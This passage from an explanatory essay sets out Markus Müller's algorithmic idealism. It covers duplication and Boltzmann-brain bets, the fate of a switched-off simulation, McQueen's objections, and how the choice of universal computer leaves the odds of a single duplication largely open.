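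Dai anticipated this reply and pointed out a drawback. If the outcomes describe what happens to both copies, they are the same wherever you are, so the probability of being the original plays no role in the decision. A defender of that probability can still use it for goals where each copy's fate has a separate value. If you care only about your own immunity, for example, every button gives you a one-half chance and the axiom holds. The weighted sums in Adlam's argument work the same way. But no set of weights over the two copies can express the wish that at least one of them be immune.

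## Algorithmic probability as a measure that does not count copies

Yudkowsky's lottery scheme appeals only to people whose expectations depend on how many copies of them there will be. The physicist Markus Müller has proposed a measure that doesn't use that number. Under this measure, the probability of an agent's next experience depends only on its present state, and the most likely experiences are those that continue the regularities already in that state. Marchal also hoped to replace physics with a measure over computations, but he never managed to define his, while Müller gives a formula.

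### What physics leaves open

Müller starts from Restriction A, a gap that he and Caroline Jones found in theories that describe an experiment completely but give no joint probabilities for what all the agents observe. Freya and Wigner each had their own probabilities, which could not be combined into joint ones, but a single agent affected by the gap has no probability at all.

Müller (2025), in *Algorithmic idealism*, imagines a dying patient who has paid a company to scan him, in a process that destroys his body, and then run him as a computer simulation. He asks his doctor whether he will really wake up in the simulation. The doctor laughs and says that there is a human being now and there will be a simulation later, and that the patient already knows both facts. Asking the simulated man afterwards wouldn't help, because he would say that he had woken up even if the patient had died and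 a new person had inherited his memories. For the same reason, the company could repeat the procedure on thousands of customers without learning how many of them had woken up.

Jones and Müller argue that the gap can arise only where something prevents outsiders from recording every agent's observations. If an outsider could record them all, she could repeat the experiment and count the results, and a theory that didn't predict her statistics would be incomplete. After Freya's duplication no outsider can do this, so any chance of green fits the outside facts. Classical physics has no rule for what Freya should expect, but quantum theory has one for Wigner's friend, a physicist in a sealed laboratory whose measurement somebody outside later reverses. The friend can use the Born rule to work out what to expect, even though no record of the result survives.

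The principle of indifference would fill the gap, but Müller doubts that it is general enough. Suppose a machine makes infinitely many copies of you, each slightly less like you than the one before. Equal weights have the same problem here as with Morgan's duplicates, and it is unclear where in the series the copies stop being your successors. He wants a rule that covers this case as well as ordinary life.

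### A chance for the next bit

Müller's theory, algorithmic idealism, has two postulates. The first is that at any moment you are a self state, an abstract pattern that includes all your memories and experiences, conscious or not, rather than any particular piece of matter that carries the pattern. If two brains are in the same state, it is a mistake to ask which of them you are, just as it is to ask whether the number five is really the number of fingers on your left hand or on your right.

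The second postulate is that you will be in another self state next, and that the likelihood of each possible next state is whatever an ideal method of induction would assign, given a full description of your present state. Müller means this as a law of nature, so it applies to insects as well as people, whether or not anyone carries out the induction.

In the simplest version, the bit model, a self state is a finite string x of 0s and 1s, and each new experience adds one bit, b. Its chance is

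P(b | x) = P(xb) / P(x).

If a universal computer, which can run any program, is given input chosen by tossing a fair coin, P(x) is roughly the probability that its output begins with x. (The exact definition also corrects for programs that stop producing output.) A program of ℓ bits is chosen with probability 2^−ℓ, so strings that have short programs are the most probable. A million zeros and the first million binary digits of π both have short programs, but a typical series of a thousand coin tosses does not, because the shortest way to produce it is to list it.

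We can see the effect in a toy machine much simpler than a universal computer. If its first input bit is 0, it prints 1s for ever. If the first bit is 1, it copies the rest of its random input. Its output begins with 111 with probability

½ + ½ × ⅛ = 9/16.

The sequence begins with 1111 with probability ½ + ½ × 1/16 = 17/32, and with 1110 with probability ½ × 1/16 = 1/32. An agent in state 111 therefore has a 17/18 chance of getting another 1 and a 1/18 chance of getting a 0. After ten 1s, the chance of a 0 is 1 in 2,050. On a universal computer, this chance falls more slowly, roughly as 1/n after n 1s, because some fairly short programs print n 1s and then a 0.

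If the bits come from a computable process, even a random one, P almost certainly converges to that process's probabilities. This result underlies Solomonoff induction, and Müller uses it to recover ordinary physics. A human brain contains a huge record of an orderly world, so the brain's most likely continuations should be the ones that physics predicts. He also proves a kind of converse for the bit model. For any computable world, if K is the length of the shortest program that generates an agent's experiences in it, there is a chance of at least 2^−K that an agent's experiences will come to look as if she lived in that world. This favours simple worlds, which Müller offers as an explanation of why the laws of physics are simple.

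### Betting against being a Boltzmann brain

In some cosmological models, Boltzmann brains, with their false memories, far outnumber ordinary brains. Suppose there is one Freya on Earth and 999,999 Boltzmann brains in exactly her state, all of which will last long enough to look at the sky. The Freya on Earth will see the usual microwave background, and the others will see hot, disordered radiation. Before they look, a bookmaker offers each a 50-cent ticket that pays $1 if its holder sees the usual background. If Freya thinks she is equally likely to be any of the copies, she puts her chance of winning at one in a million and refuses the ticket.

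Müller thinks she will almost certainly see the usual sky, and by his measure she should buy. The laws that account for her memories also account for a normal sky, whereas the radiation around a Boltzmann brain has nothing to do with its memories, and no short program produces both. Each burst of noise is improbable, but there are so many possible bursts that their chances might add up. The toy machine shows how the total can still be small. After the machine prints ten 1s, the next hundred bits can break the pattern in 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 ways. All of them require the machine to be copying random input, and the chance that it is doing so, given those ten 1s, is only 1 in 1,025. The number of Boltzmann brains doesn't enter the calculation. If Müller is right, cosmologists can't reject a model just because it predicts too many of them.

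The philosopher Kelvin McQueen challenges this argument in *Realism about the external world*, which he wrote with Müller. A self state includes information that the agent isn't aware of. In Müller's example, an insect crawls over the edge of a table, and its nervous system may register the edge before the insect notices anything, which makes falling a likely next state. McQueen suggests that the outer layers of a Boltzmann brain might similarly register the heat around it, making disintegration a likely next state. Müller replies that the vast majority of Boltzmann brains are almost uncorrelated with their surroundings. This defence is strange because the number of brains is irrelevant in his theory. He could perhaps reply instead that orderly memories combined with traces of chaos are hard to compress, so P makes such a state unlikely in the first place.

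Adlam reaches the same bet without a new law of nature. Most Boltzmann brains vanish before they can enjoy any winnings, so a bettor may reasonably decide not to care what they win. The bettor then bets as if certain not to be a Boltzmann brain. Or the bettor could care about them all equally, but hold that money is worthless to a brain about to dissolve.

These approaches can disagree if a choice can harm a Boltzmann brain. Suppose pressing a button costs $1 on Earth but spares a Boltzmann brain a moment of agony that it would pay $5 to avoid. All the copies are in the same state, so they all make the same choice.

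| How Freya decides | Value of the ticket | Value of pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, equal credence in each copy | −$0.50 | +$5.00 |
| Selfish, Müller's measure | about +$0.50 | about −$1.00 |
| Cares only about people who persist | +$0.50 | −$1.00 |
| Cares about all, but money is worthless to a Boltzmann brain | +$0.50 | +$4,999,994 |

In the first two rows, a selfish Freya has the same goal and the same beliefs about the universe, but changing the measure reverses both of her choices. In the last two rows, she needs no measure, but she has to decide whether the agony of a short-lived brain matters to her.

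### Switching off a simulation

Suppose your computer is running a closed simulation, which receives no information from outside, and one of its inhabitants is called Charlie. If you switch the computer off, the figure on your screen disappears. But the probabilities of what Charlie experiences next depend only on her self state, and her simulated world is still the best explanation of that state. Müller concludes that she will go on experiencing that world essentially as before. In the bit model, every self state has a successor, so nobody's experience ever ends. *Law without law* calls this consequence "subjective immortality".

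Suppose you interfere with the simulation by putting a giant pink rabbit in a spacesuit next to Charlie's house. The figure on your screen is astonished. But nothing in Charlie's history makes such a rabbit likely, so by Müller's formula Charlie herself will probably never see it. Müller calls the astonished figure a "changeling". It is as conscious as Charlie was and remembers her life, but it is a very unlikely continuation of that life.

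Müller also rejects the inference that you are probably simulated if most minds are, since it relies on counting minds.

Acting on Müller's theory would be rash without great confidence in it. Suppose keeping a closed simulation running costs $1,000, and you value what remains of its inhabitants' lives at $1 million. Switching it off saves $1,000 but destroys those lives if Müller is wrong, so it is worthwhile only if you are more than 99.9 per cent sure that he is right.

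No outsider could observe Charlie surviving after the machine stops, so it is hard to see what would justify confidence that he does. *Law without law* proposes an indirect test, in which success in ordinary physics would justify more trust in the theory's exotic predictions. But someone who accepts ordinary physics and thinks Charlie dies when the machine stops predicts the same laboratory results. Müller's better hope is that his theory will explain things physicists now have to assume, such as the simplicity of their laws.

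### What are they probabilities of?

McQueen and Müller wrote their 2026 paper as an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find out exactly where they disagree. They agreed to count the collaboration a success if the critic conceded that new arguments had answered an objection, or if the advocate conceded that the theory needed new ideas or revisions.

One example repeatedly duplicates an agent called Alice, much as Marchal's does, so that after n rounds 2ⁿ people remember being her. Müller says that Alice's chance of becoming a particular one of them, in state y, is P(y | x), although no outsider could ever find out which outcome "actually happened".

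McQueen asks what these chances are chances of. If they are chances that a self jumps from one state to another, then Alice's self jumps into one of her successors and seems to leave the others without a self. If a relative's self jumped into an unlikely state while you were talking, you would be left talking to a successor without a self. There would also be a definite number of selves, and McQueen thinks Müller's treatment of Boltzmann brains depends on there being no way to count selves.

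Suppose instead that a self is just a series of suitably connected states, as Parfit thought. Parfit could appeal to continuity in space and time, but Müller's self states are abstract patterns that aren't in space or time. Psychological continuity doesn't determine which state comes next either, because states in which you read the next sentence, reread this one, or stop reading all continue your present state equally well. And if a self always followed the most likely path, nothing unlikely could ever happen to anyone.

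Müller replies that his theory doesn't need selves. All of Alice's successors are equally conscious, and he treats "what will happen to me next?" as a basic question that can't be analysed further. Physicists use the Born rule successfully without agreeing on what its probabilities mean. Each successor can also look back and judge whether her history is typical by the theory's standards. Some will find that it isn't and reject the theory, much as a lottery winner might doubt that winning is unlikely, but Müller says Alice is very unlikely to end up as one of them.

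The comparison with a lottery is weak because anyone can count a lottery's tickets and winners, whereas Müller relies on the disputed measure when he calls some of Alice's successors unlikely. Ann did the same when she defended her bets on Washington.

Müller's measure can also give very different probabilities from counting. Suppose Alice's copies see either green or blue in each of 100 rounds. Counting gives each final diary a chance of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. But a short instruction, "from now on, always green", produces the diary that is green throughout. If this instruction adds 30 bits to the shortest program for Alice's present state, Müller's measure gives that diary a chance of roughly 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion, however many rounds there are. Suppose Alice is then offered a ticket that pays $10 billion to the successor who always sees green and costs every other successor $1. By Müller's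 measure, the ticket is worth about $10 billion × 2⁻³⁰ − $1 = $8.31, so she buys it. By counting, it is worth almost exactly −$1. Neither McQueen nor Müller discusses such a bet, but this result follows from the formula if the instruction is that short.

By the end of the exchange, Müller had conceded that the interpretation of his probabilities needs further work. Physicists can repeat a quantum experiment many times and compare the results with the Born rule. In general, nobody can test P(y | x) this way from outside, because Müller's predictions are private, and only someone who goes through the experiment can compare them with what happens. He doesn't think this requires him to change his postulates, but he accepts that he can't simply point to successful practice, as a quantum physicist can.

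### How far the odds are open

Suppose a program that is about to wake in the green room or the blue room wants to use Müller's measure to decide whether to pay 60 cents for the green ticket. It first has to choose a universal computer, the difficulty that Dai raised about the universal distribution. For any two universal computers U and V, there are positive constants c and C such that

c × P_V(x) ≤ P_U(x) ≤ C × P_V(x)

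for every string x. Researchers in this field usually ignore such constants, because they stay the same however long the strings become. But they can be large, and here the program is betting on a single bit. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) notes that if x is short, we can always find a universal computer that predicts whatever continuation we like. *Law without law* acknowledges that the choice of computer can give the next bit practically any chance between zero and one.

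Such a computer is easy to build. Let x be the program's state before the copying, and suppose that "x, then green" and "x, then blue" each have a probability of 2⁻²⁰ under U. (A realistic state would have a far smaller probability, which would make the effect stronger.) Now build a computer that prints "x, then green" if its first input bit is 0, and otherwise runs U on the rest of its input. It is still universal, because it can run any program for U with one extra bit in front. But green now has a probability of ½ + 2⁻²¹ and blue has 2⁻²¹, so the odds on green are more than a million to one. If the computer instead needs to read 21 zeros before it prints the built-in answer, the odds are only two to one.

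| Universal computer | Chance of green | Value of the 60-cent ticket |
|---|---|---|
| U | 1/2 | −$0.10 |
| U with a 21-bit code for green | 2/3 | +$0.07 |
| U with a one-bit code for green | over 0.999999 | +$0.40 |
| U with a one-bit code for blue | under 0.000001 | −$0.60 |

Algorithmic idealism therefore seems to leave the odds in a single duplication almost completely open. This is an inference, since none of these sources applies the result to a bet on duplication. But it fits Müller's rule that his theory predicts only what holds for every universal computer, because "green is at least as likely as blue" does not hold for all of them.

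A longer x can make the choice of computer matter less, and a real agent's state is very long. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* recommends putting everything we already know, perhaps even all of science, in front of x. This works well for tomorrow's weather, because the records contain regularities that bear on it. It doesn't help with the colour of the room, because by Restriction A nothing in science bears on which colour the program will see. A long diary of earlier duplications would help. If the program had woken in the green room about 70 per cent of the time, in no particular order, its chance of green would approach 0.7 on any universal computer. But other successors would have different diaries and different odds, and before the first duplication the program has no such diary.

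One might also object that a computer with the answer built in is unnatural. In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller tried to make this objection precise. He reasoned that unnatural computers should be hard for other computers to emulate, so he studied a process in which universal computers emulate one another at random. If the process had settled into stable proportions, they would have given each computer a natural weight. He proved that no such proportions exist for the set of all computers, and his analysis suggested that every other attempt to remove the dependence on the choice of computer must fail too. Restricting the set of computers helps somewhat, but it requires choosing which computers to include.

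Müller eventually accepted the dependence. In a dialogue in *Law without law*, a character called the Gambler says that nature doesn't contain enough structure to fix the numerical values of probabilities, much as quantum physicists say that it doesn't contain enough to fix the outcomes of measurements. An agent may choose any universal computer but must then keep to it. This protects her from the Dutch book that caught the program when it changed its weight on green from 0.8 to 0.5. But it gives her no reason to choose one computer over another, even though her choice may determine whether she buys the ticket. If she instead considers every universal computer and guards against the worst case, she will pay almost nothing for the green ticket and won't sell it for much less than a dollar. A program that adds up the two bank accounts doesn't face this problem.

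P is also hard to use in practice because it isn't computable and, as Müller concedes, agents don't fully know their own self states. *Algorithmic Idealism I* (2024) points out that the strongest theorems apply only to the bit model, in which agents never forget anything. The formula therefore can't handle Sleeping Beauty's drug, the absent-minded driver or the merging of Yudkowsky's lottery winners. Müller is still working on a version that allows forgetting.

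*Realism about the external world* acknowledges that the bit model doesn't quite supply concrete numbers, and offers a rule of thumb instead, that an agent should expect the future that is more compressible given its present state. The rule gives Freya a reason to expect the usual sky, because hot radiation would break with everything she remembers. But it gives the program no reason to expect a green wall rather than a blue one, because both continue its history equally well.
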